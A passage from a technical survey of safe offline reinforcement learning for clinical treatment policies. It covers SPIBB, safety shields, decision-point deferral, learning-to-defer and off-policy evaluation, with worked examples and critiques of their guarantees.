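Researchers therefore tune N∧. Scholl and colleagues got the best results with N∧ = 10 on randomly generated problems and N∧ = 7 on Wet Chicken, a test problem in which a boat must stay close to a waterfall without going over. Wet Chicken has only 25 positions and five actions. Their experts' policy scores about 30 on it, and the best policy scores 43. They calculated that guaranteeing a loss of at most 8 would require N∧ = 1,832,114, but the formula gives about 2.1 million with the 5% risk of failure they specify.

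Small thresholds make the formal guarantee useless. In the problem with 100 states, N∧ = 10 only limits the loss to 159 before subtracting the estimated gain, although no policy there can be worth more than 1. In one task, Wienhöft and colleagues found that thresholds based on their tighter bounds let SPIBB start improving on the experts with about half as much data. They had matched the new thresholds to a guarantee that was already too weak to be useful, so this result is evidence that lower thresholds worked well in that task, but it doesn't prove that the policies were safe.

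Scholl and colleagues also ran their corrected soft variant on Wet Chicken with a budget small enough for a meaningful guarantee. The experts' policy scored 29.5, and the guarantee ruled out anything below 21.5. With 10,000 recorded steps, the worst 1% of policies averaged 29.7, about the same as the experts. With a million steps they averaged 32.1, or 35.4 with a sharper formula for uncertainty. No run broke the guarantee, which suggests the bound is looser than it needs to be.

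The practical case for SPIBB thus rests mainly on experiments, and on the method's inability to raise the probability of a poorly sampled action. The benchmark thresholds do not transfer easily to a hospital, because researchers found them by running thousands of policies in a simulator, and because a threshold of seven would have given treatment C to everyone in the example. Someone with only a record can choose N∧ based on how much noise they can tolerate, as in the audit, but should test the resulting policy before relying on it.

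### Results on test problems

Laroche and colleagues ran their main experiment on the 25-square grid where a standard method had sometimes returned catastrophic policies. A move went in the intended direction 75% of the time. The behaviour policy had a value of 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. They generated 100,000 datasets of each size and measured the average result and the average of the worst 1%.

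The variant that may lower the probability of rare actions outperformed the behaviour policy even in its worst 1% of runs, and the original SPIBB came close. With a count threshold of N∧ = 20, both were safe and nearly optimal on large datasets. The original was slightly unsafe only when the threshold was low and the dataset contained ten recorded runs.

Two pessimistic methods had more trouble. One maximised the worst-case value and learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, so it did not head for the goal. The other penalised rarely recorded actions by lowering their reward. With the penalty set to 0.003, it matched the best methods on average, but some of its runs on small datasets were very bad. At 0.002 or less it behaved like the unsafe standard method, and at 0.004 or more it avoided the goal, like the first method.

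The benefit of keeping the experts' policy depends on how good the experts are. Laroche and colleagues generated random problems with 50 states and four actions, and behaviour policies of varying quality. When the behaviour policy was 10% of the way from random to optimal performance, the standard method did well and SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets. When it was 90% of the way, only the SPIBB methods were safe in the worst 1% of runs.

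Scholl and colleagues later compared nine methods on random problems and Wet Chicken, with 10,000 runs each. Methods that penalised uncertain values generally had the best average performance, particularly with plenty of data. Methods that restricted changes to the experts' policy usually had better worst-case performance, especially with little data. The best of these was a soft variant that counts only increases in an action's probability against its budget. Neither it nor the SPIBB variant that works this way has a guarantee.

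Xiao and colleagues' criticism of noisy benchmark data also applies to these tests. For Wet Chicken, Scholl and colleagues had to mix 10% random actions into a fixed rule, because with the rule alone the record would have contained at most one action per state.

Laroche and colleagues also combined SPIBB with a neural network to steer a simulated helicopter. The helicopter's position and speed almost never repeat exactly, so they replaced counts with a sum over recorded entries that have the same action. Each entry contributes one minus its distance from the current state, or nothing if the distance is more than one. In 300 runs for each setting, a standard deep Q-network did much worse than the behaviour policy. SPIBB did better than the behaviour policy on average when the threshold was at least 1, and also in the worst 10% of runs when it was at least 8.

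The safety proof requires exact counts for a finite number of states, so it does not cover this version. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) notes that existing guarantees mostly concern such finite problems. It extends the idea to neural networks, but for learners that keep collecting new data, which is impossible with a fixed record.

### When nobody has written down the experts' policy

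SPIBB copies the experts' probabilities, so it needs them as input. A company improving its own software can look them up, but a hospital cannot look up the probability that its doctors will choose treatment C. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) uses the recorded frequencies instead, such as the 89%, 10% and 1% in the example.

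Simão and colleagues prove that a method with a safety guarantee keeps one when it uses these estimates, but with a larger margin. With R as the largest reward for a single step and N as the number of complete runs in the record, the extra loss is at most

(2R / (1 − γ)) × √((3SA + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / 2N),

and the risk of failure rises by 2δ′. For 100 states and four actions, with rewards scaled so that no policy can be worth more than 1, keeping this term below 0.1 takes about 243,000 runs if the user accepts a further 5% risk.

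Raising N∧ does not reduce the extra term. Simão and colleagues explain that it cannot, because otherwise someone could take an empty record, pretend an optimal policy had produced it, and claim a safe improvement on that policy. The term depends on the number of runs rather than entries, so a few patients with very long stays do little to reduce it.

In tests on random problems, the estimated probabilities worked about as well as the true ones, and slightly better on average. The helicopter task was harder, because a neural network had to estimate the behaviour policy from states that never repeat. The table shows results from 1,000 datasets of each size. The behaviour policy scored 2.27 on average, and the percentages are the shares of learned policies that scored higher.

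| Method | 3,000 entries: average | Better than experts | 10,000 entries: average | Better than experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated policy alone | 1.47 | 0.2% | 1.88 | 3.2% |
| SPIBB, true probabilities | 2.85 | 92.8% | 3.34 | 99.2% |
| SPIBB, estimated probabilities | 2.29 | 58.2% | 2.97 | 97.3% |
| Soft variant, true probabilities | 2.99 | 99.0% | 3.54 | 100% |
| Soft variant, estimated probabilities | 2.48 | 76.0% | 3.30 | 99.6% |
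| Reward penalty | 0.37 | 0.6% | 3.16 | 87.6% |
| Standard deep Q-network | −0.77 | 0.1% | 0.25 | 7.6% |

With 10,000 entries, not knowing the behaviour policy made little difference to safety. With 3,000, SPIBB with estimated probabilities matched the behaviour policy on average but did worse than it in about four runs out of ten. It still did far better than the methods that ignored the behaviour policy. The simple estimate of that policy performed much worse than the original, so a hospital that replaced its doctors with an imitation of them could end up with much worse decisions before it made any improvement.

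Human experts may use information that is missing from the record, and a program that copies their action probabilities cannot reproduce the decisions that depend on it. These tests do not cover this problem, because the simulated experts used only recorded information. Suppose doctors give treatment C to the 1% of patients who cannot tolerate A or B, and nobody records the intolerance. A program that copies this frequency will give C to a random 1% of patients. Most of the patients who need C will then receive B, though the doctors would have given them C.

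### Adding a safety shield

SPIBB measures safety only by comparison with the experts, so if their policy kills one patient in ten in some state, a policy that does the same counts as safe. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) addresses this by combining SPIBB with a shield, which forbids actions that carry too high a risk of reaching a state known to be unsafe.

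The method calculates a range for every transition probability from the number of records. For each action, it finds the highest probability, within those ranges, of reaching an unsafe state before a target state, assuming that the safest available actions follow. The shield forbids the action if this risk reaches a limit θ. It also changes the experts' policy by dividing the probability of forbidden actions equally among the permitted ones. SPIBB then runs as usual, except that it treats forbidden actions as uncertain, however often they appear in the records.

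The ranges are wide when data are scarce. In a problem with 50 states, four actions and four possible next states for each, an action with 50 records has a margin of about 31 percentage points if all the ranges must hold at once with 90% confidence. If an unsafe state is among the possible next states, the shield cannot certify a risk below 20% from those records, even if none of the 50 cases ended badly. It would need about 120 records. Where no action meets the limit, Galesloot and colleagues allow the least risky one and any others close to it in risk, but the guarantee no longer applies.

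SPIBB and one pessimistic method were tested with and without shields on four problems, with 1,000 runs each. The shields generally improved both the average and the worst 1% of results on small datasets and made less difference on large ones. The clearest gain was in a version of Pac-Man with 118,000 states, where the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size.

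The comparison is not entirely even, because the shielded methods also needed someone to specify which states were unsafe and which transitions were possible. A chemical plant's engineers may be able to do this, because they know which pressures are dangerous and how the equipment is connected. Doctors can name death as an unsafe state but will find it much harder to list every change in a patient's condition that a drug could cause.

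The shield's limit also applies to each action separately and doesn't account for risks already taken. Suppose θ is 20%, and a policy takes five permitted actions in a row, each with a 15% chance of disaster. The total risk is about 56%, even if a safe alternative was available every time. The performance guarantee changes too, because the new policy's margin is now relative to the shielded version of the experts' policy. If the shield forbids a dangerous operation that saves more patients than it kills, the shielded version may be worse than what the doctors were already doing.

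## Recommending a few changes and deferring elsewhere

A program that copies doctors' action probabilities cannot reproduce choices that depend on what the doctors see in the patient, but it can leave those choices to them. The decision-point method of Sharma and colleagues recommends an action only where the record supports one, and returns "defer" everywhere else. It can learn a policy without the experts' action probabilities, which SPIBB needs.

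### The algorithm

As in SPIBB, the user sets a count threshold N∧. The version for a finite number of states has five steps:

1. For each state s, average the total discounted reward that followed the first visit in each recorded run. This gives V̂(s), the estimated value of the experts' policy. The same average, starting from the first time the experts took action a there, gives Q̂(s, a).
2. Keep an action if n(s, a) ≥ N∧ and Q̂(s, a) ≥ V̂(s).
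3. Call the state a decision point if at least one action remains. Defer in all other states.
4. Build a smaller model that contains only the decision points. For each kept action, use the record to estimate which decision point comes next, how long it takes to get there, and how much reward the patient collects on the way.
5. At each decision point, choose the kept action with the highest estimated total reward, given the current choices at the others. Repeat until the choices stop changing.

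The total in step 5 is

R̃(s, a) + Σ P̃(s′|s, a) × γ̃(s, a, s′) × V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next decision points s′. R̃ is the average reward collected on the way, P̃ is the probability of reaching s′ next, and γ̃ is the average discount for the time taken. With γ = 0.9, a decision point three steps later counts for 0.9³, or about 73% of its value. The experts make all the decisions in between, as they did in the record. An implementer should also treat the end of a run as a decision point, because otherwise the model would omit the rewards that follow the last recommendation.

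With treatments A, B and C, the doctors' average recovery rate was 61.7%, and the result depends on the threshold as follows.

| N∧ | Well-sampled treatments | Kept treatments | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A, B, C | B, C | C |
| 50 | A, B | B | B |
| 150 | A | None | Defer |

With a threshold of 150, A has more than enough patients, but its recovery rate of 60% is slightly below the doctors' average, so the method makes no recommendation. With a threshold of 10, if C's success was luck, the method makes the same mistake as a search for the highest average.

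Sharma and colleagues stress that rarely visited states still contribute to the estimates, because step 1 averages the outcomes of every run that took a given action, regardless of which states followed. The method therefore avoids the density filter's failure on the "forest" problem.

A state can count as a decision point even when doctors almost always choose the same treatment. In state 2 of the hospital's larger record, 5,990 of 6,000 patients received A. If the other ten did slightly worse, A passes both tests and the method recommends it for everyone in that state. This changes almost nothing on average, but it overrides the doctors in the few cases where they chose differently, perhaps for a good reason. A hospital could avoid this by showing advice only in states where at least two treatments are well sampled.

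Step 2 can also discard a good action because it judges each action by what happened when the experts made the later decisions. Suppose a treatment cures 50% of patients with the doctors' usual follow-up, but would cure 90% with a better one. If the doctors' average cure rate is 60%, the method drops the treatment, even if the record has enough data to identify the better follow-up.

### Using similar patients

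When states have many features, the method counts neighbours within a radius r, as in the audit. It estimates V̂(s) by averaging the outcomes of all neighbouring entries, and Q̂(s, a) by averaging the outcomes of neighbouring entries with action a. It then applies the same two tests and recommends the kept action with the highest Q̂. There is no model to train, but the program must store the whole record and search it for every new patient.

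The neighbour version plans only one step ahead. Suppose treatments X and Y both pass the tests. With the doctors' usual follow-up, X cures 70% of patients and Y 65%, but Y would cure 85% with the best well-sampled follow-up. The finite-state version can detect this and choose Y, while the neighbour version chooses X. The neighbour version may still give advice at the follow-up, but its first choice doesn't take that advice into account. Sharma and colleagues leave a multi-step version to future work.

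### Deriving the guarantee

The safety proof starts from an identity called the performance-difference lemma:

V(π) − V(π_b) = (1 / (1 − γ)) × average advantage of the actions that π takes.

Here π is the new policy and π_b is the experts' policy. The average is over the states π would visit and the actions it would take there. With γ = 0.9, a policy whose actions are on average 0.01 worse than the experts' loses 0.1 in total.

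Where the method defers, the experts choose as before and the average advantage is zero. Only the recommended actions can cause a loss. Their estimated advantages are zero or more, so the size of any loss depends on how much those estimates are too high.

McDiarmid's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's, limits how far a quantity can stray from its expected value when no single observation has much influence on it. For one action with at least N∧ runs, the chance that its estimated advantage is too high by ε or more is at most

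exp(−ε²N∧ / V_max²),

where V_max is the largest possible value. Let C be the number of well-sampled state-action pairs. The chance that any of their estimates is too high by ε is at most C times as large, which is called a union bound. Setting this total to δ and solving for ε gives the guarantee: with probability at least 1 − δ,

V(π) ≥ V(π_b) − (V_max / (1 − γ)) × √(ln(C/δ) / N∧).

The bound holds for all well-sampled pairs at once, so it also holds for any combination of kept actions. Mistakes in the planning steps can therefore make the policy worse than it could be, but they cannot invalidate the guarantee.

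The table shows how many observations each pair needs to limit the loss to 0.1, with 100 well-sampled pairs, a maximum value of 1 and 95% confidence.

| Problem | Observations per pair |
|---|---|
| One decision | 760 |
| γ = 0.9, a horizon of 10 steps | 76,000 |
| γ = 0.95, a horizon of 20 steps | 304,000 |

For γ = 0.9, this is far below the 25 million that SPIBB's original bound required in a problem with 100 states and four actions. Counting only the well-sampled pairs contributes little to the improvement, because C appears inside a logarithm. If all 400 pairs were well sampled, the requirement would rise only from 76,000 to about 90,000. Most of the improvement comes from smaller constants and avoiding the factor 2^S.

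The thresholds Sharma and colleagues used are much lower. With γ = 0.9 and 100 pairs, the bound on the loss is 6.2 for N∧ = 20 and 3.9 for N∧ = 50, although no policy in the problem can be worth more than 1. Even for the single decision among A, B and C, a threshold of 50 only rules out losses above 27 percentage points. The support for thresholds of 20 to 50 therefore comes from experiments.

The theorem also does not guarantee an improvement, because its proof uses only the fact that each estimated advantage is not negative. A hospital that wanted evidence of a gain could require the estimated advantage to exceed ε. Treatment B, with its 100 patients, would fail that test because its estimated advantage is 13 points and ε is about 19.

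### Weak points in the proof

The theorem has N∧ under the square root, but the last line of its proof has 2N∧, which would halve the requirement to 38,000. The earlier steps of the proof support N∧. The theorem for the neighbour version also has 2N∧, but its proof relies on the same argument, so a cautious user should double the number of neighbours it requires.

The proof also depends on independence. Runs in which the experts took an action contribute to both Q̂ and V̂, so errors in the two estimates are related. To deal with this, Sharma and colleagues cut each run at the point where the experts first took the action and treat all the pieces as independent. This is reasonable for pieces from different patients if no patient's treatment affected another's. But the argument also takes as given which runs included the action, and that depends partly on chance.

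In the original example, the effect is small. If each of the 1,000 patients had a 10% chance of receiving B, the number who did would typically vary by nine or ten. That would change the average recovery rate by about 0.14 percentage points.

Chance can matter more when decisions follow one another. Suppose patients reach a state only after responding well to an earlier treatment. If many happened to respond well, that state is more likely to pass the count threshold, and the same luck raises the estimated value of the earlier treatment. But the proof treats the set of well-sampled pairs as fixed. One remedy is to apply the union bound to every pair in the problem, whether or not it passes the threshold. In the example with 400 pairs, this raises the requirement to the same 90,000.

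The neighbour version's guarantee is also weaker by three times the largest difference in action-value within a neighbourhood. That difference is counted once for using neighbours' outcomes and twice for moving between the patient and one of a limited set of reference points. If neighbours' true recovery rates can differ by up to five percentage points, the guarantee is 15 points weaker, however many neighbours there are.

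None of these corrections deals with information missing from the record. In the earlier example, the record omits the patients' frailty, so the method would recommend the worse treatment.

### Results on a grid and in Atari games

Sharma and colleagues tested the finite-state version on the grid with the careless expert. The agent starts in one corner and has to reach the opposite one. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and is random otherwise. They created 500 datasets and varied their size from 10 to 500 runs. They again measured safety as the average of the worst 5% of results.

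The decision-point method improved safely on the expert by this measure and matched the competing methods on average. When SPIBB had to estimate how likely the expert was to choose each action, its worst results were poorer than those of the decision-point method, which did not need these probabilities. This comparison is more relevant to a hospital, which does not know these probabilities for its doctors.

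Raising the threshold made the results safer but lowered their average. With a high threshold, the best action was available in fewer squares, but the method more often picked a better action when several were available. Sharma and colleagues tried thresholds from 1 to 30 and found that 20 worked well.

In squares where the expert errs, the expert takes the right action on at most 10% of visits, so a square needs about 200 visits for that action to reach a threshold of 20 occurrences. In the smallest datasets, which have ten runs, most of the method's safety must therefore come from leaving the expert's mistakes uncorrected.

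The neighbour version was tested on five Atari games: Amidar, Bowling, Freeway, Pong and Qbert. Each dataset had 100,000 samples, and each learned policy played 20 episodes. The method learned good policies in all five games, but it is unclear what kind of expert it improved on. The main text describes a careless expert who takes the worst action half the time, but according to the appendix, the data came from an equal mix of two policies. These were a deep Q-network trained for 10 million steps and the same network after one million steps, described there as "less performant but reasonable".

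These experts would make very different mistakes. An expert who takes the worst action half the time makes a serious systematic error, while a partly trained network may often agree with the fully trained one. But under both descriptions, the better policy supplied about half the actions. Good choices were therefore common in the data, so the games are a weak test of what happens when experts rarely try the right action.

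The best threshold in every game was 5, the lowest that Sharma and colleagues tried. The comparison with conservative Q-learning also favours their method somewhat. They estimated values for SPIBB and the density filter with 100 decision trees, but used a network with one hidden layer of 16 units for conservative Q-learning, because its training objective does not work with trees.

### Results on hypotension records

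The medical test used records of intensive-care patients with hypotension, or dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors chose among 16 treatments, which combined four levels of intravenous fluids with four levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Sharma and colleagues used 500 patients' trajectories for training, 500 for choosing settings and 1,000 for the final evaluation.

They described each patient with 29 features, including past treatments and whether doctors had ever ordered certain tests. To measure distance, they used weights from earlier work on the same problem. Mean blood pressure, lactate and urine output each had a weight of 15, for example, and creatinine had a weight of 3. These weights bring medical judgement into the choice of neighbours, but if doctors underestimate a feature's importance, its weight may be too low.

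The decision-point method was the only one with an estimated value above that of the doctors. This estimate comes from old records, since nobody treated patients according to the policy. At a threshold of 50, the method defers on over 95% of decisions. The training data contain about 58 decisions per patient, so it would make fewer than three recommendations per patient on average. A doctor could review those much faster than advice at every step.

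Because it defers so often, the method also leaves most possible mistakes uncorrected. With only 500 patients and 16 treatments, a rare alternative seldom has 50 similar cases, so deferral in a given state is not evidence that the doctors are right there.

### Decision regions that doctors can inspect

Decision points were originally states where clinicians disagree. In *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang (2020) started from the intuition that a fixed record can support improvements only in certain states. *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment* (2021) looked for states that had enough similar neighbours but where a model could not predict the clinicians' choice.

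In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) developed this into a short list of situations for doctors to examine. They used 15,653 intensive-care stays and reduced the treatment options to four: nothing, fluids, vasopressors, or both. They counted a treatment as available if at least 20 similar patients had received it, and required at least two available treatments at each decision point, which excludes cases where the only possible advice is to do what everyone already does.

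They then grouped the decision points into regions. They split a region further if patients on different treatments within it differed too much in any feature, or if more than 20% of trajectories left it and came back within three time steps. Such loops could lead the learner to treat returning to the same region as a way to postpone a bad outcome indefinitely. This reduced 102,844 time points to 19 regions, few enough for doctors to look at every recommendation.

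Inspecting the policy revealed some doubtful advice that a single overall score would have hidden. In the two regions with the most severe hypotension, the policy recommended no treatment under two of the three reward functions. This may be because these patients usually did badly whatever doctors did, so the algorithm found little benefit in treating them. In another region, the policy recommended both fluids and vasopressors for patients who had already received high doses. Doctors might hesitate to give these patients more fluid because it could enter their lungs.

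The patient-similarity measure may hide systematic errors. Zhang and colleagues trained it to predict which treatment doctors would choose, although they also added features that clinicians considered important. If doctors ignore a feature that affects recovery, the measure may give it little weight and treat very different patients as similar. This is a reasonable concern because, in the study of heart-attack testing, the best model of doctors' choices used far fewer features than the best model of test results.

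### Learning when to defer

Deferral can also work the other way round, with a program acting by default and handing difficult cases to an expert. Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, consider a hospital that receives a fixed policy developed elsewhere and has records of its own doctors' decisions. At each step, their method compares two options: let the doctor decide now, or follow the policy now and reconsider at the next step. It defers if

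P(value of following the policy now < value of deferring now − c) > τ.

The cost c reflects the doctor's time, and τ is the risk of a worse outcome that the hospital will accept. The method calculates the probability by drawing many possible models of how patients respond, each consistent with the record, and counting how often deferring is better. The two values being compared both allow for the method deferring again later.

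Joshi and colleagues tested the method on an artificial problem, a diabetes simulator and two questions about HIV treatment based on patient records. Higher values are better.

| Problem | Policy alone | Experts alone | Policy with deferral | Share deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | −1.8 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 51% |
| Diabetes | 13.2 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 40% |
| HIV, first question | 5.8 | 14.1 | 14.8 | 34% |
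| HIV, second question | 3.3 | 5.6 | 8.8 | 46% |

The combination scored higher than the experts in every case, although the difference on the first HIV question is small enough to be due to chance. In the artificial problem, the policy made mistakes several steps before the harm appeared, and the full method deferred before the harm occurred. A version that used only the next reward ended up always deferring and scored 5.6, about the same as the experts.

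This approach is less cautious than the decision-point method where data are scarce. If the record contains almost no evidence about the policy's action, the method may estimate that the policy is about as likely to be better than the doctor as worse. With τ at 0.6, it would then follow the policy, whereas a count threshold would leave the decision to the doctor. A hospital with little variation in its records would need to set τ much lower. Joshi and colleagues also warn that deferring to a biased expert may produce biased decisions.

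A simpler approach is to treat deferral as one more action. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (2020), a study of antibiotic prescribing, gives deferral the reward of the doctor's own choice plus a bonus. The algorithm then gains from intervening only where its choice beats the doctor's by more than the bonus. This method requires knowing the outcome under every treatment. A typical record shows only what happened under the treatment the doctor chose, so the size of the doctor's error is unknown.

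In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2025) use disagreement between good policies to decide when to defer. Their method splits the data in two. On one half, it finds the policy with the highest estimated value and all the others that are nearly as good, given the noise in the data. It makes each of the others abstain wherever it disagrees with the top policy. It then uses the other half to choose among these abstaining policies, with a small bonus p for abstaining.

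To change current practice safely, the method uses the existing policy wherever the new one abstains, then tests the combined policy on held-out data. It tries several values of p and accepts the first policy whose lower confidence bound shows an improvement. In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, it returned a policy worse than the existing one at most 5% of the time, as intended. With at least 1,000 cases, it found improvements more often than the alternatives, but with 500 or fewer, a method that never abstained did better.

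The theory covers single decisions between two treatments. It assumes that the record omits nothing important and that every patient has at least a minimum chance of receiving each treatment. The error bound grows with the inverse square of that minimum, so reducing the minimum from 10% to 1% makes the bound 100 times larger. The guarantee is therefore much weaker when experts hardly ever try the alternative.

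### Sets of acceptable treatments

A program can also narrow the doctor's options without picking one. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) suggests showing all treatments that lead to nearly the same outcome. Doctors and patients can then choose among them based on factors the reward leaves out, such as side effects, cost or the patient's wishes.

They require the value to stay within a fraction ζ of the best possible, even if the doctor always picks the worst treatment in the set:

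V(s) ≥ (1 − ζ) × V*(s) in every state.

The allowance is a percentage because a fixed loss matters more to the sickest patients. With ζ = 10%, a patient with a 90% chance of survival could lose nine percentage points, while one with a 10% chance could lose only one.

The requirement must cover the whole sequence of decisions. Suppose a program assumes that all later choices will be the best ones, and lists every treatment whose value is within 10% of the best. If a doctor picks the worst listed treatment five times in a row, the patient's chance of survival could fall to 0.9⁵, or 59% of the best possible. Tang and colleagues avoid this by assuming, when they calculate each treatment's value, that the doctor will choose the worst listed treatment at every later step. They prove that their learning method converges if patients never return to an earlier state and rewards are never negative.

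The method needs the best possible value, V*, as an input, and V* is hard to estimate from a record with little exploration. In the original example, V* would be C's 80% recovery rate, and ζ = 10% would admit any treatment above 72%. The method would offer doctors B and C, although only ten patients received C.

The decision-point method provides a more cautious set of actions. Every action it keeps in a state has enough records and looks at least as good as the experts' average. The guarantee covers every combination of these actions, so a hospital could show doctors the whole set instead of only the top choice. Doctors could then use their own preferences to choose between similar treatments without weakening the guarantee, provided its assumptions hold.

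### Warnings about treatments to avoid

In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) aim only to identify treatments that doctors should avoid. They define a dead end as a state from which death is certain, whatever treatment follows. Their learner receives a reward of −1 when a patient dies and 0 otherwise, without discounting. A treatment's best achievable action-value, with its sign reversed, is then the lowest possible probability of death after that treatment.

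They turn this into a limit on how often a policy may choose a treatment:

π(a|s) ≤ 1 − lowest possible probability of death after a in s.

If a treatment leads to death or a dead end at least 80% of the time, a policy that obeys this limit chooses it at most 20% of the time.

This kind of advice suits systematic errors in one respect, because the mistaken treatment is common in the records and a hospital can estimate fairly well how patients fare after it. But a treatment with poor outcomes may still be the best one available. Fatemi and colleagues' system raises its most serious warning when the estimated risk of death exceeds 25% and a second network's estimate of the chance of recovery is also low. A treatment that cured 60% of patients, while the rest died, could trigger this warning even if every alternative were worse.

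They applied the method to records of 19,611 patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. In the test data, it flagged more than 12% of the treatments given to non-survivors 24 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. Because most patients survive, that rate still produces a noticeable number of false alarms. If each of the 282 non-survivors and 2,660 survivors in the test group contributed one treatment at that point, there would be about 34 correct warnings and 16 false ones.

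Fatemi and colleagues found that treatments with better estimated values were available before patients deteriorated, and suggest that the doctors' choices may have contributed to some deaths. The warnings could also reflect how ill the patients already were. The two groups had similar estimated values and organ-failure scores before the first warning. This is evidence against a large difference in recorded severity, but it doesn't rule out an unrecorded one. Fatemi and colleagues had not tested the system at another hospital or asked clinicians to assess its advice on which treatments to avoid.

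### Whether doctors would follow the advice

The benefit of a recommendation depends on how often doctors follow it. If they followed the advice to use B for half of the patients, chosen without regard to their condition, the estimated gain in the original example would fall from 13.3 percentage points to about 6.7. Any loss from bad advice would also halve. Doctors who used additional knowledge to reject the advice when it was wrong could do better than either the program or their usual practice.

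Doctors may pay more attention to rare advice than to constant advice. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* notes that doctors suffer from "alert fatigue" when computers interrupt them too often, and suggests that they may be more likely to use an algorithm's input if it intervenes less. Zhang and colleagues propose that, after expert review and prospective testing, a hospital could turn their short list into written guidelines that need no computer at the bedside. These arguments are plausible, but they are not measurements of what doctors do.

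Recent results leave the question open. Yan et al. (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, keep the learned policy within regions the data support and report a 78% reduction in estimated mortality on sepsis records. An estimate from old records cannot show whether doctors would accept the treatments, and a hospital would need strong confirmation of so large a reduction before relying on it. The simulations by Sawarni and colleagues do not involve doctors either. *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* describes most models in the field as tools for generating hypotheses, with bedside use "still a long way off".

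Doctors may also find it hard to judge a recommendation when nobody recorded why their colleagues acted differently. Zhang and colleagues read the notes of 50 patients whose doctors had departed from the learned policy. The notes contained general plans, such as reducing vasopressors as tolerated, but no reasons for the specific choices, so the reviewers could suggest explanations but not confirm them.

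Systematic errors make acceptance harder still. If doctors share a mistaken belief about a treatment, they are likely to reject recommendations that contradict it, and a panel of colleagues reviewing the recommendations may do the same. Sound advice can look as wrong to them as advice based on a gap in the records. Showing the doctors the number of similar patients, their outcomes and the main differences between the treatment groups would at least let them check the advice against something besides their own opinion.

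## Testing a change and collecting the missing data

A review panel can judge whether a recommendation is plausible, but a hospital also needs to estimate how its patients would fare under the new policy. Off-policy evaluation makes this estimate from records collected under a different policy, in this case the doctors' own.

### Reweighting past records

Importance sampling gives more weight to records in which the experts happened to act as the new policy would. For a record with H decisions, the weight is

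w = [π(a₁|s₁) / π_b(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_H|s_H) / π_b(a_H|s_H)],

where π is the new policy and π_b is the experts' policy. The estimated value is the average of w × total reward over all records. For a policy of always giving treatment B, the 100 patients who received B each have a weight of 1/0.1 = 10, and the other 900 have a weight of 0. The estimate is 75 × 10 / 1,000 = 75%, which is B's recovery rate.

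The method is right on average if the experts sometimes take each action that the new policy would take. But the weights multiply, so it works badly for long sequences. Suppose the new policy always picks actions that the experts chose half the time. Only about 1 in 1,024 ten-step records then matches it throughout. With 500 records, there is a 61% chance that none match, which makes the estimate zero. If one record matches and ends with a reward of 1, the estimate is 1,024/500, or about 2.05, even if no policy can be worth more than 1.

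Jiang and Xie's error bound for importance sampling grows with the square root of R^H/n, where R is the largest ratio of the new policy's probability of an action to the experts' probability of it, H is the number of decisions in a sequence, and n is the number of records. If R is at most 1 + 1/H, then R^H stays below 2.72 however long the sequence is. Importance sampling can therefore evaluate small changes to the experts' policy over long sequences, but not large changes.

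The effective sample size measures how many equally weighted records would be about as informative as the weighted ones:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw².

The effective sample size equals the number of records when all the weights are equal, and is close to 1 when one record has nearly all the weight. The table shows the effective sample size to expect from 500 records when there are two actions at each step and the experts choose each half the time.

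| New policy's probability for its preferred action | 10 decisions | 20 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 338 | 228 |
| 75% | 54 | 5.8 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 0.03 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.0005 |

An effective sample size below 1 means that most sets of 500 records would contain nothing useful about the policy. Calculating it from the actual weights may give a larger number, because the few runs that should have huge weights are probably missing. The average weight should be close to 1, so an average far below that is a warning that these runs are missing.

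Deferring to the doctors makes a policy much easier to evaluate, because each deferred decision contributes a factor of 1. Suppose a policy makes three recommendations per patient and defers otherwise. About 125 of 1,000 records match if doctors already choose each recommended action half the time, but only about one matches if they choose it 10% of the time.

### Other estimates and their assumptions

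**Weighted importance sampling** divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. The estimate can no longer exceed the best recorded outcome and usually varies less, but it is slightly biased. It also can't make up for a lack of matching records. If only one of 500 records matches, the estimate is that patient's outcome.

**Doubly robust estimates** start with a model's prediction and use the weighted records to correct it. For a single decision, the estimate is the average predicted reward under the new policy plus the average of w × (actual reward − predicted reward). Suppose a model predicts that B cures 70% of patients. The cure rate among the 100 patients who received B was five points higher, so the correction is 100 × 10 × 0.05 / 1,000 = 0.05, and the estimate is 75%.

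The estimate is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the model or the probabilities are right. If someone wrongly believes that doctors give B to 20% of patients, the weights are half what they should be, and ordinary importance sampling estimates a recovery rate of 37.5%. With the same weights, the doubly robust estimate is 75% if the model predicts B's rate correctly, and 72.5% with the model that predicts 70%. The estimate can therefore be wrong when both the model and the probabilities are wrong. Jiang and Xie note that the weighted and doubly robust versions have the same general difficulty with long sequences as the basic method.

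**Fitted-Q evaluation** avoids multiplying weights. It starts with any guess about the value of each action in each state. For every entry in the record, it calculates a target equal to the immediate reward plus the discounted value, under the current guess, of the new policy's action in the next state. It fits a model to these targets, uses that model as the next guess, and repeats. Apart from fitting errors, each round multiplies the remaining error by at most the discount factor γ, so with γ = 0.95, a hundred rounds reduce the error to at most about 0.6% of its original size.

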